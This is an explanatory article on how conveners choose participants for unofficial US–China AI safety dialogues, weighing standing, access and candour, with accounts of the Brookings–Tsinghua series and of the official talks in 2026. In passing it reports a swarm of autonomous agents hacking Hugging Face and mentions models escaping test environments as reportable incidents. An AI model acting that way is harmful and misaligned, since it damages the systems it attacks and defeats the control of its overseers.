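# Choosing participants for unofficial AI safety dialogues between rival states

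## What unofficial AI dialogues are and who takes part

An unofficial dialogue on AI safety is a meeting, usually one of a series, at which people from rival states discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. The participants may be scientists, former diplomats and military officers, policy scholars or staff of AI companies. A think tank, university or private mediation group normally hosts the meeting, and the discussion stays confidential so that people can try out ideas they might later drop. Most of the cases described here involve China and the United States, because companies there build the most capable AI models.

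The convener is the person or organisation that designs such a meeting and issues the invitations. A convener has no power over governments and little over events, but does control the guest list, which largely determines what the group can discuss and whether anyone in power hears about it afterwards.

### Tracks and backchannels

Diplomats sort contacts between states into numbered "tracks". People use the labels loosely, but asking who sends the participants and under what instructions separates the tracks well enough for practical purposes.

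In **Track I** dialogues, governments send serving officials, who carry instructions from their capitals and whose statements count as the position of the state. In **Track II** dialogues, a convener invites the participants, who carry no instructions and cannot commit anyone. Many still have links to government, and everyone at the table knows that a retired ambassador, for example, may brief former colleagues the following week.

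**Track 1.5** dialogues bring together serving officials and people from outside government. The officials attend "in a personal capacity", which means that their ministry knows they are there but is not responsible for what they say. In practice, the line between personal and official views is blurred, because the officials know their minister's views and have careers to protect.

In a **backchannel**, by contrast, a leader secretly sends someone with instructions, bypassing the ministries that would normally handle the matter. The classic example is Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, which prepared President Nixon's visit. A backchannel emissary carries a message and returns with an answer, unlike a Track II participant, who brings only opinions and knowledge. Backchannels and Track II are easy to confuse because both are discreet and can involve private citizens. The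 difference matters to a convener because participants who come to believe that one of them speaks for a president will treat that person's passing remarks as offers.

### Why rival governments tolerate unofficial talks

The simplest reason is that a government risks very little in such talks, since it can use a good idea that comes out of them and disown a bad one.

Governments also learn from contact with the other side. In July 2026 former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They meant official talks, but the same motive applies to unofficial ones, and presumably to both governments. It also explains some of the wariness on each side, since anything one participant learns has been disclosed by another.

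Another reason for unofficial dialogues is that official channels break down. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, gives several examples. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the later collision of an American EP-3 aircraft with a Chinese jet had led to similar pullbacks. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Unofficial dialogues have sometimes been more durable. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman looks back on seven years of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in which he took part, including two years when the governments held no formal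 talks on AI risk.

Governments lack much of the relevant knowledge about AI. Kimmel observes that both governments are still forming their positions and recruiting experts, while the expertise is in company laboratories, universities, think tanks and AI safety organisations. Unlike with nuclear weapons, the state neither owns the technology nor employs most of the people who understand it.

None of this means the two governments trust each other. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that expects Beijing to concede little and to draw talks out while Chinese companies catch up, and notes that Beijing may see American proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. Either government may also want only to appear to be talking. These objections are weaker for unofficial dialogues, because participants don't negotiate anything, but they still apply, because a government can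 point to a dialogue as proof of good intentions and ignore whatever the participants conclude.

### Two routes to influence

An unofficial dialogue can matter in two ways. The first is **transfer**, the movement of ideas or information from the meeting into official policy. For example, a participant may brief a ministry, write a memorandum, or take a government post and bring the ideas along.

It is hard to show that ideas pass from unofficial dialogues to governments. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called for communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents because one state could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety, summarises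 the argument. Four months later the US Treasury Secretary proposed such a mechanism to China. The idea may have reached American officials through unofficial dialogues, since Xiao's centre co-hosts the oldest series listed below. It is equally possible that they thought of it themselves, because incident hotlines are a familiar Cold War device.

The second route bypasses governments. Companies and scientists control much of what makes AI systems more or less dangerous, including which tests a model must pass before release, what information about a hazard to publish, and when to stop an experiment. A researcher who is convinced by a foreign colleague's argument can act on it at work without waiting for a treaty. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI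 safety*, cite the hack among the reasons for growing calls for common safety standards. Engineers are likely to understand such an incident before any foreign ministry does, which is why this route deserves attention. Its weakness is commercial competition. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the diplomats arrange.

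### The main series

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel's article of September 2026. The figure covers Western countries generally, so the number of purely American–Chinese series is probably smaller. It also doesn't show how often each dialogue meets or who listens to it, and several publish little. Three of the better-known dialogues show how differently conveners have chosen participants.

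| Series | Convener | Start | Main type of participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China Track II Dialogue on AI and National Security | Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy | October 2019 | Former officials and security scholars |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Safe AI Forum, with a group of senior scientists | October 2023 | Eminent AI scientists |
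| Geneva meetings on AI | Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation | July 2023 | AI company staff and policy experts |

The Brookings series began three years before the release of ChatGPT, when the subject was mainly AI in weapons. The other two date from the year after the release, when more people had come to fear the models themselves.

### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held a single meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, and the two delegations had rather different expertise. Later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Concordia AI, in its newsletter, credits that agreement to the May meeting. Official talks then stopped for two years.

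President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He thought they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

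On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI safety had returned to the official agenda, but as an item in the eighth round of trade talks, handled by officials who work mainly on the economy. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, perhaps the most contentious AI issue between the two countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

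President Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two sides would establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round of the dialogue in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

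Less is clear about the November round. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments still had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi urged the two countries to address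 AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump spoke against global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

So the known result of November is a statement of interest by the two leaders. It is unclear whether the promised round took place as a separate meeting. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

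### What the official talks leave undone

Events in 2026 suggest that unofficial dialogues still have a purpose once governments start talking, because the governments have agreed on a channel without publicly settling what it should be used for.

According to EconoTimes, public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. These questions are partly technical. Someone has to define how a model's escape from a test environment differs from an ordinary software fault, and decide when a foreign government should be told. Experts who aren't acting on government instructions can work through invented cases together and find out where they disagree, without weakening anyone's negotiating position. Xiao has proposed a similar approach, using joint or parallel scenario exercises.

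Vocabulary needs the same patient work, since the governments do not share a name for their own forum. Kimmel warns that words such as "secure" and "controllable" can mean protecting users in one capital and protecting a national industry in the other, so an agreement built on them would carry little weight. Bessent expects the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which China's public summary does not mention. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views also appear in Concordia AI's newsletter, favours exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that Washington alone had defined. An unofficial meeting is a good place to find out how far apart those positions are.

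Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as missing from the official effort, but an unofficial convener can invite engineers from the private sector.

However, a group's view of what is possible depends on who is in it. For his article, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and saw more urgency. The sample is weak evidence about either profession, because it included only thirteen people, drawn largely from one author's contacts. Still, a convener who invited only people from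 Track II and AI safety could easily end up with an agenda that experienced negotiators would consider hopeless, while inviting only former officials might leave out the more ambitious ideas.

A convener may want participants of every kind but has a limited number of seats. A serving official can take an idea straight back to a ministry but must speak carefully, while a retired one can speak more freely but may have lost touch with former colleagues. A famous scientist will get a hearing almost anywhere but may know little about how governments make decisions. A company engineer knows the current systems but must protect an employer's secrets. An independent scholar is free to say anything but may have no influence. Part of the difficulty is what scholars of Track II call the autonomy dilemma, in which closeness to government helps ideas reach policy but limits independent thinking. If each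 country has ten seats, inviting a second engineer may mean leaving out a retired general, and whether that is a good exchange depends on what the convener wants the meeting to achieve.

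## Setting the purpose and weighing standing, access and candour

A convener should settle the purpose of a dialogue before drawing up the guest list, because a person who is an excellent choice for one purpose can be a poor choice for another. Many organisers choose participants by instinct, according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a blog article from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa. The article recommends that they start from a "theory of change", a worked-out account of what kind of dialogue they want, why they want it and what effect it might have. An organiser who never wrote one down will also find it hard to tell afterwards whether the meeting achieved anything.

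The choice then depends largely on three attributes. Standing is the reputation or rank that makes others take a participant seriously. Access is the ability to be heard by decision-makers. Candour is the freedom and willingness to depart from the official position. One person rarely has all three in full. A minister's adviser, for example, may have excellent access but no standing outside the ministry.

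*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) offers a model of which form of dialogue suits which circumstances and participants in peacemaking. Dialogues on AI differ enough from peace talks that a convener has to work some of this out again.

### What four purposes require

If the purpose is a shared technical understanding, for example of how far a particular safety test can be trusted, expertise in the systems matters most, followed by candour. A researcher who won't admit that a safety test failed, or that nobody in the laboratory knows why it passed, has little to teach a foreign colleague. Access to ministers hardly matters, since participants can apply what they learn in their own work.

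*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, encourages technical discussion partly because technical questions more often have right answers that people can look for together. It also warns that such discussion can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and that institutions may not let their staff attend if they fear this. The convener therefore wants participants who are open about failures and doubts but can keep quiet about methods.

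A group developing new policy options first needs candour, which means including people who can say things that no official could. It needs access later, perhaps much later, because governments take up outside ideas mainly when they happen to be looking for a new approach. If a convener had to choose, candour would probably come first, because a good idea can be passed to officials later, but access is of little use to a group with no new ideas.

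A public warning to governments depends mostly on the participants' standing, because the message is short and readers judge it largely by who signed it. Access helps less than usual, since ministers can read the statement in the press. Guest and colleagues suggest that a joint public statement could show each country that experts in the other are worried too, but they note that it will attract less attention if the organisers keep the participants' names secret. The convener therefore needs people who can be named publicly without undue risk.

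A statement of this kind can influence policy. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the summary statement of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA research. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had made the recommendations more legitimate, but journalists would ruin most other kinds of unofficial dialogue.

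For a channel in a crisis, access matters most. Someone on each side must be able to reach a decision-maker within hours and relay a message accurately. Original thinking is of little use here and may do harm. The two people must also already trust each other. There seems to be no documented case of an AI dialogue serving as a crisis channel, so this ranking rests on reasoning alone. Such a channel is also close to the limit of what counts as Track II. Once a government tells a participant what to say, that person is acting as a backchannel emissary, and the others at the table ought to know it.

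Many conveners will want to pursue two or three of these purposes at once. But the purposes conflict, most obviously over publicity, so it helps to decide which should take priority when a seat is in dispute.

### How ideas travel, and the autonomy dilemma

Three of the four purposes require the dialogue's results to reach official policy. The best-known account of how this should work comes from Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran confidential workshops between Israelis and Palestinians for about four decades. Kelman says in Nicholasen's interview article, *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, that the workshops aimed both to produce new insights and ideas in the individual participants and to carry those changes into political debate and decision-making at home.

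For that to happen, participants have to learn something and be willing to repeat it at home, and people there have to believe them and have some use for what they hear. Even a successful dialogue can make participants less credible at home. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues observe in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that participants may change in ways that seem to bring them closer to the adversary. A former colleague who notices the change may well discount what the participant now says.

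Peter Jones, who has run Track II dialogues and written a handbook on them, described the resulting difficulty in the magazine Canadian Government Executive. Officials are wary of outside ideas, which complicate their work, or they fear losing control of an issue. Conveners respond by inviting "influentials", Jones's term for people whom officials already know and trust, often retired senior officials. They are few and tend to think alike, so the same small circle can come to dominate one dialogue after another. Their shared conclusions reach officials easily but may contain little that officials had not already thought of.

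The convener can instead choose people with few connections to government. They are more likely to think independently, but officials don't know them and have no particular reason to listen to them. This is the autonomy dilemma, and Jones sees no easy answer to it. He advises conveners to be aware of it and to keep working to stop the discussion from becoming an exchange of official positions.

The dilemma is worst for a dialogue that seeks new policy options, since it needs both independent thinking and officials who will listen. It matters less for a public warning, which can reach governments through the press. Technical meetings face the same dilemma with employers instead of ministries, because the people best able to change what a company does also have the most reason to be guarded about it.

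The trade-off between access and candour also affects the two delegations differently. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer links to government, on average, than their American counterparts, and think this may limit what they can say. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms control. A convener may therefore have trouble getting candour from one delegation and access to government through the other.

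### Burton and Kelman on officials

John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat who helped invent these workshops, believed it would be useless to include officials. According to CIPS, he reasoned that officials come to defend positions and treat every exchange as a zero-sum bargain. He wanted people who were close to power but did not make the decisions themselves, because they would know official policy without having to defend it and could take new ideas back to those in charge.

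Burton tried the method in London in December 1965 with participants from Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, which were then in a low-level armed dispute. Mitchell writes in an article on these early workshops that one of Burton's main aims was to get away from posturing and the endless repetition of official bargaining positions. But Burton still dealt with governments, calling on the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president before a second workshop, on Cyprus, in 1966.

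Kelman sat on the panel of academics who guided the Cyprus workshop, and later developed the method in his own work. He preferred people who had political influence but no official post that restricted what they could say. They included journalists, former officials, scholars active in politics, members of parliament, party workers and local leaders. The list includes parliamentarians, so the rule evidently excludes people who make or carry out government policy, not everyone with a public position. Demirdöğen (2011), in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, adds that Kelman's participants came from the mainstream of their societies and stood near the political centre, so that their ideas would have some chance of affecting policy. Each side usually had three to six participants. Some were what Demirdöğen calls "preinfluentials", such as advanced graduate students who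 hoped to enter politics.

Burton and Kelman thus looked for much the same people, but they left officials out for different reasons. Burton objected to officials' habit of defending a position. Kelman worried that officials could not speak without fearing that the other side would take their remarks as policy. Retirement removes Kelman's difficulty almost at once, since nobody can mistake a retired official's remark for a government's offer. It may do nothing about Burton's, because someone who has defended a position for thirty years may go on defending it. A convener considering a retired official should therefore ask how that person argues, as well as when they left office.

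Kelman's preference for mainstream participants addresses a separate concern, whether people at home will believe a participant who returns with a new idea. This preference is harder to apply to AI. A convener could judge where the centre of Israeli or Palestinian politics lay from the parties and movements, but opinion on AI risk is still forming and does not follow party lines neatly. As a rough substitute, a convener could ask whether people who disagree with a candidate about AI still take that candidate seriously.

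### Seven personal qualities

People with identical careers can behave differently in a closed meeting, so practitioners also consider character. Guest and colleagues list seven qualities, adapted to AI from Jones's handbook and Burgess and Burgess's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*. Because those handbooks mainly concern violent conflict, Guest and colleagues say only that they suspect many of the qualities matter for AI dialogues too. They do not explain how to look for these qualities, so the suggestions in the right-hand column below are only common sense.

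| Quality | What a convener can check before inviting someone |
|---|---|
| Sees the problem realistically, including the technical and political obstacles | Articles, talks and testimony |
| Tends to follow the rules of the dialogue | Conduct at earlier closed meetings, according to their organisers |
| Has good connections to the groups that the dialogue should influence | Past posts and advisory roles, and the opinion of people in those groups |
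| Is ready to look beyond official positions and develop new ideas | Publications, or a private conversation if the candidate cannot publish dissent |
| Wants to solve the problem | Little, apart from a record of sustained work on it |
| Has good interpersonal skills | The opinion of people who have sat in meetings with the candidate |
| Has a reputation as thoughtful, honest and trustworthy | The opinion of people on both sides |

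Some of these qualities conflict. The autonomy dilemma is the tension between having good connections and being ready to look beyond official positions, yet the list includes both as qualities of one person. Realism can also weaken the wish to solve the problem, since people who know every obstacle may have stopped believing in a solution. In Kimmel's small survey, the former officials who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic on most topics than the people from Track II and AI safety work. A convener may need to invite both pessimists and people who are more hopeful.

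Rule-following also poses a slight problem, because someone who scrupulously keeps the rules of a dialogue may be just as scrupulous about those of a ministry or company, which usually forbid the more interesting remarks. A reputation for trustworthiness depends on who is judging. Guest and colleagues warn that contact with a rival country can damage a participant's credibility at home, so the person the other side trusts most may be losing trust where transfer has to happen.

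A candidate's connections and past conduct are fairly easy to check. Motives are harder to judge, and it is hardest to predict how the candidate will behave with these particular people in the room. Kelman's workshops began with separate briefings for each side, and the convener of an AI dialogue could use such a briefing to notice, for example, that someone intends to read out a prepared statement. It would be too late to withdraw the invitation without giving offence, but the convener could still talk to the person about it.

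### What profession predicts

A candidate's profession is the easiest thing to find out, and there is some evidence on how far it predicts behaviour. Berezhnova (2022) interviewed 18 members of Track II networks in the Asia-Pacific for *The point is to not be diplomatic*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Half the interviewees were academics, and the others came from governments, think tanks and other organisations.

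Interviewees told Berezhnova that serving officials often repeat their government's position, despite the agreement that they attend in a private capacity. Other participants tolerate this, and one advised waiting for such speakers to finish. Some officials, aware of how this sounds, say little in the sessions and concentrate on personal relationships. Retired officials are freer in principle, but one interviewee thought that after 30 or 40 years in the system they found it hard to change their views and risked losing friends if they did. Another complained that former officials wanted to agree texts line by line when the group should have been discussing ideas. These accounts fit Burton's objection better than Kelman's.

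Academics spoke more independently, and several said they could because a university would not punish them for disagreeing with the government. Their colleagues complained that they preferred theory to concrete proposals. People from business were the least prepared. One used language that broke the Southeast Asian norm of not interfering in other states' affairs, and others at the meeting gently corrected the mistake. Company engineers at an AI dialogue could easily make similar mistakes, and a short briefing beforehand would prevent some of them.

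The division between diplomats and others was far from clear-cut, however. Some people who had never been diplomats described themselves or their colleagues as representatives of their country. An interviewee said the drafters in one Track II process censored their own recommendations so that the government would accept them. Candour also varied with the subject. One interviewee said Chinese participants kept to the official line on Taiwan and the South China Sea but spoke frankly about less political matters. A convener should therefore ask what a candidate can be candid about, since an expert who must be careful about export controls may be quite open about the weaknesses of a safety test.

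These findings are suggestive at best. Two-thirds of the interviewees lived in Canada, only five were women, and Berezhnova found about half of them through other interviewees, which favours people who know one another. The thesis relies almost entirely on what participants said about themselves and their colleagues, and academics complaining about officials are hardly neutral. Berezhnova could watch only one day of an online conference. None of the work was about AI dialogues, and 18 interviews cannot show how common this behaviour is.

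### Spreading the requirements across the group

Since hardly anyone has every quality, the main solution is to look for them across the group as a whole. A delegation has access if two of its members can get a minister's attention. The convener can then give the other seats to people who are unknown to ministers but understand the technology or are willing to say awkward things. This eases the autonomy dilemma but doesn't remove it, because the independent members must still speak, and the well-connected ones must listen, be persuaded and take the ideas home.

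A convener should require every participant to be honest and respect the rules, because one person who quotes a colleague to a newspaper can silence everyone at the next meeting, however discreet the others are. Access, standing and original ideas can be spread across the group, but each delegation needs its own mix. If all the candid participants are American and all the well-connected ones are Chinese, the dialogue may carry American ideas to Beijing but no Chinese ideas to Washington.

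Participants should know roughly who among them has influence. Guest and colleagues point out that trust can suffer when an organisation acts against the views its member expressed in the dialogue. The damage is smaller if the others understood from the start that this person did not control the organisation's decisions.

A more serious weakness of a mixed group is that candid participants may fall silent when powerful ones are in the room. An engineer may worry less about the foreigners across the table than about a senior compatriot who influences research funding or promotion. The evidence for this in Berezhnova's interviews is indirect and mixed. One interviewee said that experts who depend on a government for money or position find it very difficult to speak for themselves. Two others complained of grandstanding, which Berezhnova links partly to seniority. But a participant who felt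 junior and inexperienced, and who had once worked in a foreign ministry, found the meetings fairly equal and much more so than the ministry.

The Chatham House Rule, the usual confidentiality rule, lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. This protects a speaker from the press and from absent colleagues, but not from a senior compatriot who was in the room.

Smaller working groups are more promising. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a broader group had got stuck, because their shared experience gives them a basis for trust. AI engineers could likewise meet without the senior figures and report their conclusions without names. But the well-connected participants would then miss the argument. If Kelman was right that the change happens in the participants themselves, a former minister who has only read a page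 of conclusions will defend them less well than one who heard the engineers disagree.

A convener can recover some of what is lost by leaving plenty of time for meals and breaks. Many of Berezhnova's interviewees considered informal conversation at least as important as the formal sessions, and some people will say things during a break that they would never say in a session. The engineer can then tell the former minister privately which of the agreed conclusions are shaky.

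## Serving officials, retired officials and independent experts

Whether a candidate works for a government now, used to, or never has is a good first guide to how much standing, access and candour they will bring. The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical member of each group, and many individuals will differ. Serving advisers have their own row because they do not fit neatly into any other group.

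| Group | Standing | Access | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officials | High while they hold the post | Direct, but mostly to their own superiors | Low |
| Retired officials | High, and slow to fade | Good at first, then falling with time and changes of government | Moderate |
| Serving advisers | High at home, less clear to foreigners | Good, often on a narrow subject | Varies with the subject |
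| Independent experts | Depends on their reputation in the field | Uncertain | High |

A serving official's post brings both standing and restrictions. Ministries share Kelman's worry about stray remarks, so careful ones decide beforehand what their officials can say. Attending in a personal capacity helps less than one might expect, because a government cannot easily disown an idea that one of its own directors proposed. An official may therefore contribute almost nothing to two days of discussion but still be very useful the following week, by explaining the other side's thinking to a minister. Junior officials are less useful for this because they report to a superior who may not pass anything on.

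Retired officials normally speak without instructions, and their government can disown them without much embarrassment. They also know how a ministry reaches decisions, which outsiders often get wrong. But they must still keep the secrets they learned in office, and some hope to return to government. Their access depends on knowing people in office, so it declines as former colleagues leave. In the United States it can also drop suddenly when a new president replaces the political appointees at the top of every department. China's ruling party does not change, but a retired Chinese official's contacts eventually leave office too.

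Independent experts don't have to explain themselves to a minister, so they can say that their own government's proposal won't work, but the ministry can ignore what they write. They may get officials' attention by publishing something useful, or by persuading a better-connected member of their own delegation.

### Serving advisers

In both countries, some professors and research centre directors also advise the state. A Chinese delegation is likely to include more of them, because most leading Chinese universities and think tanks are state institutions. "Independent" therefore means different things on the two sides. An American professor described as independent usually has no duties to the government. A Chinese professor may speak just as freely in a meeting, but may also write advice for a ministry or represent a semi-official body abroad. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina,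 the views Chinese experts publish on AI are not government policy but do help shape the domestic debate.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), for example, travelled to New York in 2025, where members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue presented their work. On the same trip she spoke at UN headquarters about the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to CISS. When a delegation from the centre attended UN discussions in Geneva the following June, CISS (2026) described it as sharing China's perspectives on AI governance. These activities show that Xiao has a public role beyond that of an ordinary academic, which a convener ought to know about, but they don't show that she acts under instructions when she meets Americans.

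Academic titles can also hide past office. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs runs another unofficial AI dialogue with Americans. Its delegation in February 2025 included Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor who had been deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue*. Colin Kahl, who has headed the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is a professor at Stanford and a former US under secretary of defense. Both belong among the retired officials despite their academic titles.

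Researchers at military universities are harder to classify. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese team in 2021, was deputy director of an institute at the National University of Defense Technology, according to CISS. Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University moderated a session in June 2024. Both universities belong to their country's defence establishment, though neither researcher's job title suggests a role in making policy. If a convener counts such people as serving officials, a Track II meeting that includes them is Track 1.5. The two hosts should agree on this before sending invitations and tell everyone what they decided.

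A convener can usefully ask any adviser which subjects the government consults them on, whether anyone expects a report afterwards, and whether anyone has told them what to say. An expected report is no reason to withdraw an invitation, since the convener usually wants officials to hear about the discussion, but undisclosed instructions would make the adviser a backchannel emissary.

### Who attends the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

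Former officials were involved from the beginning. In the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public webinar transcript, Xiao recalled that the idea came up after an AI session at a forum in July 2019. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round took place that October. Fu's counterpart was John Allen, then the president of Brookings and a retired four-star US Marine Corps general.

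CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) has the fullest published list of participants, with 17 names from the Chinese team in April 2024. Only two, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, were retired officers. Both were senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, including nine with posts at CISS, and they were largely scholars of international relations, security or law. Liu Wei, who ran a laboratory on human–computer interaction, was the only one whose listed post was clearly in engineering.

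The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so the real proportions may be different. Earlier rounds also had members with closer ties to the state. According to CISS (2020), speakers at a public session in December 2020 included an engineer from a state-owned electronics group and the secretary-general of the Chinese arms control association. The engineer, the secretary-general and Zhu Qichao are all absent from the 2024 list, but they may have left or preferred not to be named.

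There seems to be no equivalent list for the American team. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), one of the dialogue's main products, credits only "the U.S. experts". Public accounts of various rounds and events together name eleven Americans. At least four of them (Allen, Kahl, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman) had served in government or the armed forces. The others include Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. The accounts mostly name people who gave speeches or chaired sessions, so former officials are probably overrepresented among the eleven.

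Some conveners are more open about who takes part. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from a separate dialogue on the digital economy, came with a list of both delegations' members, so outsiders could see who had made the recommendations.

Going by the published names, former officials lead the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, while scholars make up most of the known Chinese team. The hosts have not published their selection criteria, but the subject matter explains much of the choice. The first rounds dealt with AI in weapons, including which targets should be off limits and how much human oversight a weapon needs. Someone who has commanded forces knows how orders are passed along and where a machine's mistake might go unnoticed. Serving officers know this too, but they can rarely discuss it with a rival. In *Development, Application, and Governance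 of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS lists retired officers, alongside scholars and think tanks, as people who can keep discussing crisis decisions and the risks of military AI.

The other likely reason is access, since a former under secretary is well placed to tell the Pentagon that such talks are feasible. According to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024), the two teams worked discreetly partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

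A June 2024 commentary on China-US Focus criticized this kind of composition, complaining that foreign policy and military professionals filled most of the seats in AI Track II dialogues and left few for technical experts and industry. The criticism has more force now than when the dialogue began, because by the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, the agenda included loss of control over AI systems, biological security and alignment (CISS 2026). A retired general has no particular advantage on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. More than 40 people attended that round, compared with just over 20 in 2021, so the hosts may well have brought in more technical people, but no published list confirms it.

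Kahl's case also shows how quickly access can change. After serving in the Biden administration, he headed the American delegation while that administration was still in office, so many of the people who needed to hear about the dialogue were his recent colleagues. He was still attending at the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). By then President Trump's appointees had been running the Pentagon for ten months, so Kahl probably had fewer contacts in government, though he knew as much about defence policy as before.

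### Keeping officials nearby but outside the room

In May 2024, at about the same time as their governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, American and Chinese experts met unofficially in Thailand to discuss military AI. One of them was Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who had joined the dialogue around 2020, right after he retired. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards. Another participant, a former senior US official who spoke anonymously, said former officials could also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

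The former official described a scenario the group had used in earlier meetings, in which an AI-enabled weapon kills a pilot from another country by mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the side that called it an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The former official thought this persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles and talk about testing. This is a good example of what people with operational experience can contribute, although the account of what Chinese colleagues learned comes from one American.

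The discussion was not always so constructive. The same former official recalled a Chinese participant proposing a safety level of 75 per cent and then asking, possibly as a joke, whether the cost would be "one dead American". The American called this participant "a Chinese official", but the speaker may have been serving, retired or neither. Even experienced participants use these labels loosely. The American also assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind, because an intelligence report might get the group's ideas to Beijing faster.

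A paper with 22 recommended practices for testing military AI followed in December 2024. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the experts in the dialogue as academics and former officials. The paper seems to come from the Thailand series, since it covers the same subject and includes the former official's proposal for standards on investigating serious incidents. Zhang Ling, one of the two retired officers on the Tsinghua list, has also taken part in the dialogue run by the organisers of INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), who published the full paper. One name proves little, but it suggests that conveners may be drawing on a small supply of retired Chinese officers willing and able to attend, especially as they too may need permission to travel.

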